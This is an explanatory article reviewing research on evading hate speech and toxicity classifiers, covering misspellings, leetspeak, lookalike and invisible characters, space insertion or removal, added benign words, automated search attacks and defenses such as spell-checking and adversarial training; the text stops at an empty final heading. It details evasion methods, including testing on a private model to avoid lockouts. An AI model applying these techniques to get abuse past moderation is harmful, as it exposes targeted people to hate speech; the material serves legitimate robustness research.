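# Typos, spacing changes and added words that fool hate speech classifiers, alone and in combination

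## What hate speech classifiers read and what an evader can change

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels a text as hateful or not, or scores how likely it is to be hateful. Websites use classifiers because people post more comments than human moderators can read. Some classifiers look for "toxicity" or "abuse" instead, which are somewhat different categories, but they work in much the same way. Small edits to an abusive message, such as a misspelling, a missing space or a few friendly words added at the end, can make a classifier pass a message that people still understand. Security researchers call this an evasion attack. How well an edit works depends heavily on the units into which the classifier splits the text and on how researchers count success. Both also matter for the harder question of whether combining several kinds of edit works better than using the best one alone.

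### From text to decision

A hate speech classifier first splits a message into tokens, the units a model reads, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. Many classifiers also clean the text at this stage, and *Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, lists the usual steps, such as dropping very common words and reducing "loving" to "love". The classifier then turns the tokens into features, which are numbers recording, for example, how often each token occurs. A feature can also stand for an n-gram, a run of n neighbouring tokens. The word 2-grams in "I hate you" are "I hate" and "hate you".

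During training the program works through thousands of texts that people have already labelled, and it sets a weight for each feature. In logistic regression, the simplest model in this literature, the score comes from a weighted sum of the features:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and score = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

Here each x is a feature and each β is its weight. The second formula converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, with a sum of zero giving 0.5. A positive weight on "hate" raises the score, and a negative weight on "thanks" lowers it. Neural networks take more steps to get from the words to the score, but they also produce a number of this kind.

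A site that uses a classifier's scores needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as hateful. Coral, a comment platform for news publishers, uses 0.8 by default. A higher threshold lets more abuse through, and a lower one flags more harmless comments. An evader only has to bring a message's score below the threshold, so an edit that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.75 works on a site that uses 0.8 but not on one that uses 0.7.

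If an evader misspells the message as "I htae you", a word-based model won't recognize "htae", because its vocabulary was fixed in training. It replaces every word outside that vocabulary with the same placeholder, the unknown token, so its input becomes "I", unknown, "you", and any weight that "hate" carried is lost. The effect on the classification depends on the kind of text in which the unknown token appeared in the training data. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found that one of their neural networks, trained on only about 2,400 tweets, had come to associate the unknown token with harmless text. This made the network seem very good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones. It left 89 percent of the merely offensive tweets unflagged, but on average more than 40 percent of the words in those tweets were outside its vocabulary.

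A character n-gram model uses runs of consecutive characters as features, so a misspelling removes only some of them. With spaces written as underscores, "i_hate_you" contains eight runs of three characters. The misspelled version keeps "i_h", "e_y", "_yo" and "you", but loses "_ha", "hat", "ate" and "te_", the four related to hating. Misspellings affect short words most. When "worthless" is misspelled as "worhtless", three of the seven runs inside the word survive ("wor", "les" and "ess"), so the model can still use them. Reading characters is therefore only a partial defense against misspellings, and it works better for longer words. Most current language models read pieces of words, somewhere between whole words and single characters.

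### The evader's aims and limits

The evader wants a hateful message to pass as ordinary speech and still reach the person it is meant for. Gröndahl and colleagues assume the evader has complete control over the message but no access to the model's internal parameters. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) also describes an attack of this kind, called a black-box attack because it uses only the classifier's outputs. The evader submits a phrase, looks at the score, changes a word and tries again until the score drops. A real commenter may learn less than that, perhaps only whether the comment appeared. But some news sites warn people before they post that a comment looks abusive, as Rieder and Skop (2021) describe in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, and an evader can tell that an edit worked if the warning disappears.

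The message must also stay readable. Hosseini and colleagues require the edited text to contain the same abusive language as the original. Gröndahl and colleagues accept edits that take some effort to read, reasoning that the evader mainly wants to get the message across. Neither team tested its edited texts on readers, though Gröndahl and colleagues drew on psychological studies of jumbled words.

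An evader can make three kinds of edits. Changing letters turns "you are an idiot" into "you are an idoit", and changing spaces turns it into "youareanidiot". Adding harmless words leaves the insult intact, as in "you are an idiot breakfast garden music".

Typos and spacing changes have much the same effect on a word-based model, since both turn familiar words into unknown tokens. Added words leave the weight of "idiot" unchanged but can lower the total score by adding features that count towards harmless text. This is a reason to expect some combinations to work better than others. Once a misspelling has made "idiot" unknown, splitting the word can hide little more, but adding harmless words may still lower the remaining score.

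### Three measures of success

Many studies report F1 on the hate class. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the hateful class runs from 0 to 1, and a successful attack lowers it. Some papers report macro F1 instead, which is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and ordinary classes. Macro F1 usually falls less because the attack leaves the ordinary texts unchanged.

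Attack success rate, a more direct measure, is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after editing. A third measure, change in score, is the difference between a text's scores before and after the edit, and needs no threshold.

An attack success rate cannot be converted into a drop in F1 without more information, because the drop also depends on how many ordinary texts the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose a test set holds 100 hateful texts. The classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 ordinary texts, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. An evader then edits all the hateful texts, and the classifier catches only 40 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The attack success rate is 50 percent, and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 100 ordinary texts instead of 20, the attack success rate would still be 50 percent,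 but F1 would fall by less, from 0.57 to 0.33.

The change in score is an even less direct measure of evasion. With a threshold of 0.8, a text that drops from 0.82 to 0.78 gets through, while one that drops from 0.99 to 0.81 stays blocked even though its score fell further. Readers therefore can't tell from an average drop how many messages got through unless they also have the individual scores and the threshold.

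### The 2018 test bed

Gröndahl and colleagues ran the experiment that gave the three families of edit their usual names in work on hate speech. They rebuilt five classifier designs from four earlier papers. They trained one design on three datasets and the other four on one each, which makes seven pairs of model and data.

| Model | Reads | Training and test data | F1 on the hate class before editing |
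|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Characters | Wikipedia comments: personal attacks or not | 0.75 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | Characters | The same Wikipedia comments | 0.75 |
| CNN+GRU (a neural network that reads words in order) | Words | Tweets: hate speech or anything else | 0.43 |
| CNN+GRU | Words | Tweets: racist or sexist, or neither | 0.76 |
| CNN+GRU | Words | Tweets about refugees and Muslims: hateful or not | 0.69 |
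| LSTM (another network that reads words in order) | Words | Tweets: racist or sexist, or neither | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression | Words | Tweets: hate speech, merely offensive, or neither | 0.50 |

The starting scores differ considerably, and the two lowest come from the same collection of tweets, in which only 1,430 of 24,783 are hate speech. A fall of 0.3 is about 70% of a starting score of 0.43 but about 39% of a starting score of 0.76.

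The team tried two attacks from each family. To change letters, they swapped two letters in the middle of a word or replaced some letters with digits that resemble them, a simple form of leetspeak. To change spaces, they split each content word with one space or removed every space in the message. To add harmless words, they put between 10 and 50 random words at the end, either common English words or words typical of the non-hateful part of the training data. This last attack assumes the evader has a good guess at what the classifier learned from. They ran all six attacks on seven pairs, for 42 tests, and edited only the hateful texts. They then tried another attack that combined two kinds of edit.

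Different model designs scored about equally well when the team trained them on the same data; on the Wikipedia comments, macro F1 ranged only from 0.85 to 0.87. When the team tested a trained model on a different dataset, macro F1 dropped to between 0.11 and 0.51. A figure for how much an attack hurts "a CNN+GRU" therefore describes that network with the particular training set used.

Some of the difference between the character-based and word-based models may come from the texts they classified rather than from whether they take characters or words as input. Both character-based models classified Wikipedia comments, and all five word-based models classified tweets. The comments average 84 words and the tweets about 20, so the same 30 added words make up a much larger part of an edited tweet.

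These designs predate 2019, and none is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The 42 results are therefore historical, but they remain useful because the models are simple enough that one can usually see why an edit worked.

### Perspective, a moving target

The other common classifier in this literature is Perspective, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The main score is for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

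Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) complain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that researchers often confuse the two. Gröndahl and colleagues had shown the difference by adding one swear word to "I love you", which raised its toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

Rieder and Skop explain Perspective's score as the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic, not as a measure of how bad the comment is. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections. A score of 0.8 therefore need not mean that eight readers in ten would object. Researchers also use different thresholds. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues,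 2023) counts a text as toxic above 0.5, while Gröndahl and colleagues wanted their edited messages below 0.40, the limit for Perspective's own label "unlikely to be considered toxic". An edited insult that scores 0.6 would not count as a successful evasion by either standard, but it would pass at Coral's default.

Perspective's classifier has also changed over time. According to Rieder and Skop, the early work was based simply on which words a comment contained, and the version in use when they wrote represented each word by a list of numbers standing for its meaning. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues then presented a model in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) that reads bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. Their tests included disguised but readable spellings. The results of an attack on the 2017 service are therefore weak evidence of how well the same attack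 would work on the newer model.

Jigsaw did not always announce when it retrained the models. It ran an announcement group but warned that it could not report every update, and Hartmann and colleagues note that users could not stay on a fixed version. The updates soon affected attack research. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues got a score of 0.89 for "It's stupid and wrong" and 0.17 after misspelling "stupid". Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the test the following year and got 0.88 for the original and 0.82 for the misspelling, so the attack no longer worked.

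Scores for unedited texts can also change when a classifier is updated. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored about 100,000 prompts from a popular test set released some two and a half years earlier. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent, though they reported 49. Anyone who compares an old score for an original message with a new score for its edited version therefore risks mistaking an update for a successful attack. The comparison is only safe if both scores come from the same version of the model, which in practice means collecting them at the same time.

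Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can look up the scores of comments in the archive but can't use it to score newly edited ones, so nobody will be able to rerun the published attacks on Perspective after it closes.

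## Changing letters inside words

Letter edits change the spelling of words but not their order. An evader can swap, repeat or drop letters, insert punctuation or invisible characters between them, or replace them with digits or lookalike characters from other scripts. Nearly all of these edits cause a word-based model to turn the edited word into the unknown token. Some edits harm a character-based model's performance more than others.

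### What each edit removes

With a space on either side, "idiot" contains five three-character sequences: "_id", "idi", "dio", "iot" and "ot_". One small edit removes one to four of them.

| Edit | Example | Runs left, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letter | idiiot | 4 |
| Inserted dot | idi.ot | 3 |
| Dropped letter | idot | 2 |
| Digit in place of a letter | idi0t | 2 |
| Two letters swapped | idoit | 1 |

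Repeating a letter does the least damage because the rest of the word stays in order. These counts are only a rough guide, since real character-based models use runs of several lengths. The two that Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt use runs of one to five characters, and swapping letters doesn't change which single characters a word contains.

The effect of inserted punctuation depends on how the program cleans the text. All seven models in that study remove punctuation first. If a program deletes the dot, "idi.ot" becomes "idiot" again and the edit has no effect. If it replaces the dot with a space, a word-based model gets two unfamiliar pieces.

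A word-based model has no entry for a leetspeak spelling unless it appeared in the training data, as popular ones may. A character-based model loses more of a word's character runs with each letter replaced. If digits also replace both i's in "idi0t", none of the five runs remains.

Lookalike characters fool classifiers just as digits do, but readers can barely see the change, if at all. For example, a computer treats the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a" as a different character. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) attributes the failure to the step that splits text into tokens. The new characters are not in the model's dictionary, so the word becomes the unknown token or is split into the wrong pieces.

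Replacing letters with lookalikes still works on some transformers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested it on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a transformer that reads pieces of words. The detector caught every sample before editing. When lookalikes replaced 5 percent of the characters, about 15 per text, 13 percent of the samples got past it. When they replaced 20 percent, 41 percent of the samples got past, and replacing more characters did not change that share. The test did not involve hate speech, but RoBERTa splits words into pieces the same way for any classification task.

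Invisible characters take up no room on the screen, so an edited "idiot" looks normal to a reader, but a word-based model has no entry for it. A character-based model loses the same character sequences as it does when a dot is inserted. A website can undo the edit by removing invisible characters before it classifies a comment. *Invisible Threats* (2023) cites earlier evidence that these characters can affect commercial language tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The characters also have to reach the reader intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, checked whether edited messages survived delivery, and the researchers then limited their hidden edits to invisible and lookalike characters.

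### The 2017 examples and their retests

Hosseini and colleagues took nine sample comments from Perspective's demonstration site and edited the insulting words by hand. Their paper appeared four days after the site opened on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington, where the team worked. One comment, about climate change, ended by calling anyone who disagreed an idiot. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" cut the comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20.

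The team also found that a misspelling that lowered the score of one sentence lowered the score of others too, so an evader could build a reusable list. Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 0.34, as you would expect if the model treats them all as the same unknown token. But it was "somewhat robust" to random misspellings of insults inside a phrase. The nine published edits are therefore successes found by trial and error, and we can't tell from them how often a typical misspelling worked.

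Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same nine pairs of sentences in 2018. Ye, Le and Lee resubmitted two of the edited sentences in 2022 (*NoisyHate*, 2023). In each pair of scores in the table, the original sentence's score comes first.

| Edited words | 2017 | 2018 | 2022, edited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.88 |
| stuipd | 0.89, 0.17 | 0.88, 0.82 | |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.90 | |
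| st.upid | 0.86, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.38 | |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.98, 0.79 | |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91, 0.11 | 0.97, 0.53 | |
| id.iots | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.99, 0.70 | |
| mo.ron | 0.80, 0.13 | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.86 |
| S c r e w | 0.79, 0.17 | 0.90, 0.78 | |

The average score of the edited sentences rose from 0.14 in 2017 to 0.72 in 2018. By then, misspellings alone barely lowered the scores of the two sentences that relied on them, by 0.01 and 0.06. Inserted dots alone still lowered the scores of five sentences by between 0.19 and 0.54. Six of the nine edited sentences would have passed at Coral's default threshold of 0.8, but only one would have passed at 0.5.

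By 2022 the score for "mo.ron" had risen to 0.86, and a threshold of 0.8 would have caught both retested sentences. Ye and colleagues give no new scores for the unedited versions, so we can't tell how much the edits still lowered the scores. It is also unclear what had changed. Perspective's byte-level model doesn't explain it by itself, because Lees and colleagues launched that model in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the existing ones, including English, unchanged.

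A published example is a poor test of a later model, because developers may have read the paper and fixed that example. Li, Ji and colleagues (*TextBugger*, 2018) told the companies whose services they had fooled, and the companies replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. A developer can fix one known misspelling without fixing the model's weakness to that kind of edit, so a fair retest needs new edits. "Idiiot" no longer fooled Perspective, but when Ye and colleagues tested it with misspellings collected from real users, its accuracy on toxic comments fell from 81 to 67 percent at a threshold of 0.5.

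### Typos and leetspeak on seven classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues wrote programs to edit many texts by the same rules. Their typo program edits only words of at least four letters. It favors swapping letters that are close together and near the middle of the word, because psychologists have found that changes there harm reading less than changes to the first and last letters. Their leetspeak program always replaces a given letter with the same digit.

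They also tried two countermeasures. The first, which they tried only on typos, was to run the edited texts through a free spell-checker before classifying them. The second was adversarial training, which means adding edited examples with their correct labels to the training data. They added an edited copy of every training text, hateful or not, which doubled the training set. All the figures below are F1 scores on the hate class.

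| Model | Unedited | Typos | Typos, spell-checker | Typos, adversarial training | Leetspeak | Leetspeak, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Multilayer perceptron, characters | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CNN+GRU, words (hate speech or anything else) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
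| CNN+GRU, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| CNN+GRU, words (refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The character-based models lost 19 to 27 percent of their starting scores, and the choice of edit made little difference. The word-based models lost 28 to 67 percent to typos and 73 to 100 percent to leetspeak. Word length probably explains part of that gap. The typo program skips words of three letters or fewer, so "you" and "are" stay in the vocabulary, whereas leetspeak can put a digit in a word of any length.

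A higher score on unedited text did not protect a model against the edits. One of the CNN+GRU networks, trained on the same tweets as the LSTM, scored higher than it on unedited text (0.76 against 0.70) but lower on both edits.

On typos, adversarial training brought every model back to within 0.09 of its starting score. The spell-checker did about as well on most models but much worse on the network trained on about 2,400 tweets, which recovered only to 0.43. On leetspeak, adversarial training brought six of the seven models back to within 0.02 of their starting scores or above them. The largest gain over a starting score, from 0.69 to 0.76, may be chance, because that dataset has only 414 hateful tweets for training and testing together.

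These results somewhat overstate how well the defense works, because the team trained the models on output from the same programs it later used to attack them, and a real evader could choose different digits.

### Why fixed substitutions are easier to undo

A fixed rule gives each word exactly one disguised form. Randomly swapping two inner letters can give a word of n letters up to (n − 2)(n − 3)/2 misspellings, which is 3 for "idiot" and 21 for "worthless".

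The difference matters for adversarial training because the edited copy of the training set contains only one typo for each occurrence of a word. A word that occurs hundreds of times will add most of its misspellings to the vocabulary, but a long insult that occurs once will add only one, and the evader's program will probably produce a different one. A fixed rule always produces the same misspelling, so a single occurrence is enough. The defender may not even need to retrain, since a short program could turn the digits back into letters, as Gröndahl and colleagues point out. The program would have to leave real numbers unchanged.

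Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, found the same pattern with accented and lookalike letters. One version of their attack gave each letter a single accented substitute, and another picked at random from up to 20 substitutes per letter. Their repair program replaced every unusual character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark whose picture was most similar. This almost completely undid the single-substitute version on all four language tasks they tested, including classifying toxic comments.

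The repair program did less well against varied substitutes, some of which look more like a different letter. For one comment, the classifier's probabilities for six labels, such as insult and threat, added up to 3.29. Fixed substitutes cut the total to 0.11, and the repair program raised it to 3.57. Varied substitutes cut the total to 0.82, and the repair program raised it only to 1.69.

Random letter substitutions are less of an obstacle when they come from a known list and the model reads small enough units. Lees and colleagues disguised English comments by replacing letters at random from a list of readable substitutes. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. All the models got worse as the share of replaced letters rose from 0 to 50 percent, though the byte-level model still scored highest. After further training on comments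 with 30 percent of the letters replaced, the byte-level model recovered fully, to 0.860. A model that reads pieces of words reached 0.845, 0.021 short of its score on undisguised text. A byte-level model can learn what each substitute stands for, but a word-based model would need training examples of each combination.

Spell-checkers correct a misspelled word more reliably when more of it is left. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) tested a spell-checker on a word-based LSTM that sorts news stories into four topics. Misspellings cut the LSTM's accuracy from 88 percent to between 12 and 15. The spell-checker brought accuracy back to 82 percent when the misspellings had an extra letter, 77 percent when they had two letters swapped and 62 percent when they had a letter missing. With two letters missing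 from each edited word, accuracy reached only 34 percent. Missing letters are harder to correct because the spell-checker has to guess them, whereas an extra letter leaves the whole word in place. Hosseini and colleagues warn that spell-checking may also cause more false alarms.

### How programs find the words that matter

Most words have little effect on a classifier's score, so changing their letters does little to fool it. Misspelling "are" in "you are an idiot", for example, barely changes the score. In 2018 and 2019, several teams wrote programs that find the influential words and edit only those.

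The simplest version of DeepWordBug, a program by Gao and colleagues, replaces each word in turn with the unknown token and records how much the classifier's score changes. Suppose "you are an idiot" scores 0.90. If replacing "you" lowers the score to 0.88 and replacing "idiot" lowers it to 0.30, the program misspells "idiot" first. Other versions compare the score of the text up to and including a word with the score of the text before that word. None of these versions requires access to the model's internals.

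The team tested the ranking method on eight collections of news, reviews, questions and email, with at most 30 letter changes per text. It cut a word-based network's accuracy by an average of 63 percent of its original value, compared with 7 percent when the program chose words at random. For a character-based network, the reductions were 49 and 11 percent. For the word-based network, choosing the right word mattered much more than how the program misspelled it.

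Misspelling can also make a text more likely to be flagged. In the email collection, 70 percent of the unknown tokens occurred in spam, so misspellings worked better at making ordinary email look like spam than at making spam look like ordinary email. The same could happen with a hate speech classifier if the hateful texts in its training data contained more unknown tokens than the ordinary texts.

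TextBugger, the program by Li and colleagues, also searches for the best edit. It first sets aside any sentences that the classifier would not flag on their own. It then deletes each remaining word in turn to measure how much the score depends on it. Starting with the most important word, it tries five edits on each and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It stops when the classifier's answer changes, or fails if the edits alter the text's meaning too much.

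TextBugger had an attack success rate of 60 percent against Perspective and changed about 6 percent of the words. DeepWordBug had a success rate of 34 percent and changed 10 percent of the words. Gröndahl and colleagues had already found the 2017 misspellings mostly useless, so a search could still find new edits that worked after the old ones had failed. Running the edited comments through a commercial spell-checker cut TextBugger's rate to 36 percent.

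The 60 percent reflects more than letter edits, because only three of the five edits change letters. Of the other two, one inserts a space and one replaces the word with a near-synonym. The program most often replaced a letter with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard. Tests on three classifiers that Li and colleagues trained themselves show the value of the search more clearly. Editing a random tenth of the words succeeded at most 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 95 percent for a version of TextBugger that could use the classifiers' internals.

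VIPER, the program by Eger and colleagues, replaces each character with a similar-looking one at a fixed probability, without searching for the most effective changes. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) sets the probability at 10 percent to keep the text more readable and at 40 percent for a better chance of fooling the classifier.

Toxic comment classification was the least affected of the four tasks in the original VIPER study, losing 30 percent of its AUC only when VIPER replaced 90 percent of the characters. AUC understates the damage, though, because random guessing still gives an AUC of 0.5. When VIPER replaced 10 percent of the characters, 24 percent of toxic comments got a lower total across the six labels, but this figure includes any decrease, however small.

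VIPER's success depended partly on luck. In 55 percent of the successful cases, it happened to change one of 20 offensive words on a list the team drew up. In one comment, it put an accent on the word "he", and the total score rose slightly, from 3.26 to 3.39.

TextBugger and DeepWordBug need to query a classifier many times for each message. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) avoided this by training a network to imitate a slower search. They first trained their own toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments. Because they had access to its internals, they could calculate which single character change would push it furthest toward the wrong answer, make that change, and repeat until the classifier got the text wrong. They then used the saved steps to train the second network to predict which character in a text to change and what to change it to. This network produced edited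 texts 19 to 39 times faster than the main searches it imitated, and it needed about 5 changes on average to fool their classifier, compared with 56 for random changes.

The team then edited 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer flagged them, and sent the edited versions to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67. The team counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain. After editing, 42 percent of the comments no longer counted as toxic. Some of those had only become uncertain, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 might still have flagged them.

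This kind of attack weakens one of the defenses that Hosseini and colleagues had proposed, temporarily blocking users after several failed attempts. That defense relies on evaders doing their trial and error on the live service. An evader who tests edits on a private model makes no failed attempts on the live service while searching, though fewer of the edits will work there. When Li and colleagues edited comments to fool their own logistic regression model, 92 percent of the edits succeeded against that model and 38 percent also succeeded against Perspective. For comments edited to fool their two neural networks, the rates against Perspective were 26 and 23 percent.

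## Adding and removing spaces

Adding or removing spaces leaves a message's letters in order but changes where words begin and end, which most word-based programs identify by spaces. Gröndahl and colleagues found that removing every space harmed all seven classifiers more than inserting one at a random point in each content word (a word that carries meaning, such as "idiot", unlike "are" or "an").

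### What a word-based model receives

When an inserted space turns "you are an idiot" into "you are an id iot", a word-based model still gets "you", "are" and "an", but two unknown tokens replace the insult. Splitting a word can also produce a different known word. For example, "hate" can become "h ate" or "hat e", and the model then applies the weight it learned for "ate" or "hat".

If a message has all its spaces removed, the model receives only one unknown token. "Youareanidiot" and "haveaniceday" become the same input, so the model has to classify them the same way. If it associates the unknown token with hateful text, it will flag every message without spaces. Otherwise, it will pass them all. An evader who can't test the model therefore can't be sure that removing the spaces will work.

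Some word-based models have no placeholder for unknown words. The logistic regression model that Pajola describes uses the 10,000 most common word n-grams from its training data and ignores everything else. A message without spaces normally contains none of them, so every x in the weighted sum is zero and only the constant β₀ remains. The model computes a score for each of three classes, so the constants alone decide which class it predicts. Khieu (2019) repeated the 2018 experiments in *TSAR*, a master's project, and similarly found that after space removal, the table of numbers that should have represented the words in the CNN+GRU networks contained only zeros.

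### What a character-based model keeps

A character-based model treats the space as one more character. The table shows what each edit does to the eight three-character runs in "i_hate_you".

| Edited message | Runs kept | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| i_ha_te_you | 6 | hat, ate |
| ihateyou | 3 | i_h, _ha, te_, e_y, _yo |

Gröndahl and colleagues found that removing spaces is more harmful than inserting them, even though removal keeps both runs that lie wholly inside "hate" and inserting a space in the word destroys them. They suggest that the runs marking where words begin and end may be especially useful for classification.

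One of Pajola's examples supports this. The character-based logistic regression model gave "You are a child" a 0.92 probability of being a personal attack, apparently because it had learned to associate the character sequence "you a" with abuse. That sequence includes a space, so removing the spaces would eliminate it.

Another, simpler explanation is that insertion changes only the content words, while removal changes the whole message. "You are an idiot" has 14 three-character sequences, counting spaces. Splitting "idiot" after the "d" destroys two of them, and removing all the spaces destroys nine. The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from losing word boundaries and how much from losing so many sequences at once.

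### Results on the seven classifiers

The table gives F1 on the hate class. The last column is for character-based models that the team trained on text without spaces.

| Model | Unedited | Spaces inserted | Inserted, adversarial training | Spaces removed | Removed, adversarial training | Either edit, trained without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
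| Multilayer perceptron, characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| CNN+GRU, words (hate speech or anything else) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| CNN+GRU, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| CNN+GRU, words (refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| LSTM, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.02 | – |
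| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – |

Removing spaces lowered the scores of all five word-based models to 0.00 or 0.01, so they must have classified messages with no recognizable words as something other than hate speech. Hateful texts were the minority in every training set, and a model with no other information tends to choose a larger class. A model trained mostly on hateful texts might have labeled these messages as hate speech.

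Inserting spaces had no effect on the character-based models, but the word-based models lost between 40 and 91 percent of their starting scores. The size of the loss depended heavily on the training data. The CNN+GRU model lost 43 percent when trained on the racist and sexist tweets, and 91 and 88 percent when trained on the other two collections. The LSTM, trained on the same tweets, lost 40 percent.

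Inserting spaces did more damage than typos to three of the word-based models and less to the other two. An inserted space usually replaces a word with two unknown tokens, while a typo usually produces only one. The extra token should do the most harm when a model associates unknown tokens with harmless text. The network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims is known to make this association, and its score fell to 0.23 with typos and 0.08 with inserted spaces.

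### Retraining with edited text

Adversarial training against inserted spaces brought the word-based models back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their starting scores. Gröndahl and colleagues had expected it to be of limited use, because a message can be split in many ways. A word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places, so there are 4 ways to split "idiot", 8 ways to split "worthless" and 32 ways to split a message that contains both. One likely reason the training worked is that a model only needs to recognize some of the pieces, even if its training data never included the whole message split in the same way. The word "idiot" can produce just eight pieces, from "i" and "diot" to "idio" and "t".

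Adversarial training barely helped the word-based models when the team removed the spaces. Each training message becomes one very long word in the vocabulary, so a model that has learned "youareanidiot" still has no entry for "youaresuchanidiot". The character-based models recovered completely, because the two strings share most of their character sequences. But when the team trained these models against inserted spaces, which had not hurt them before, their scores dropped from 0.75 to 0.71.

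Another option for a character-based model is to delete all spaces from the training texts and incoming messages. "You are an idiot", "you are an id iot" and "youareanidiot" then become the same string, so adding or removing spaces has no effect. But the model can no longer learn anything from spaces, which lowered the score of the logistic regression model by 0.01 and that of the multilayer perceptron by 0.03.

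Khieu tested the same two designs on the same Wikipedia comments and found that this defense lowered scores much more, from 0.76 to 0.64 for logistic regression and from 0.74 to 0.65 for the multilayer perceptron. Khieu had to rewrite the attack programs because the 2018 team had not published its code. That can't explain the gap, since deleting all the spaces cancels the attack however the program carries it out. Differences in how the two studies trained or tested the models may explain it. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, and a site would need to measure it on its own comments.

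### Spacing edits on working services

Pajola also tried each edit on Perspective in 2018, using the nine sentences from the 2017 study. The average score was 0.94 before editing, 0.66 with inserted spaces and 0.50 with all spaces removed. After removal, six of the nine sentences scored 0.51, although their lengths and insults differed. One would expect this if Perspective were scoring a single unknown token each time. The other three scored 0.39, 0.46 and 0.56, so something else must have affected them. Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a blog post about the research, also concludes that Perspective was word-based at the time.

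At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, all nine sentences would have passed with their spaces removed, and seven would have passed with spaces inserted. At a threshold of 0.5, only two would have passed with spaces removed and one with spaces inserted, because a score of 0.51 is just above that threshold.

A larger test had similar results. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, removed the spaces from posts in a collection of about 20,000 hateful tweets. They counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.66. Without spaces, 79.8 percent of the posts no longer met that threshold, and another 3.6 percent received no score. HateSonar, an open-source classifier based on logistic regression, stopped labeling 48.3 percent of the posts as hateful or offensive. These are percentages of all the posts, including any that the classifiers had not flagged before the change, so the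 attack success rates among posts originally flagged could be higher.

For comparison, typos in the one or two most toxic words of each post moved 31.2 percent of posts out of Perspective's toxic range and 20.9 percent out of HateSonar's. Removing spaces is a larger edit, however, because it changes the entire message. The paper appeared in 2025, but its newest references date from 2019, so the Perspective results probably describe the service as it was then.

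### Restoring the spaces with a dictionary

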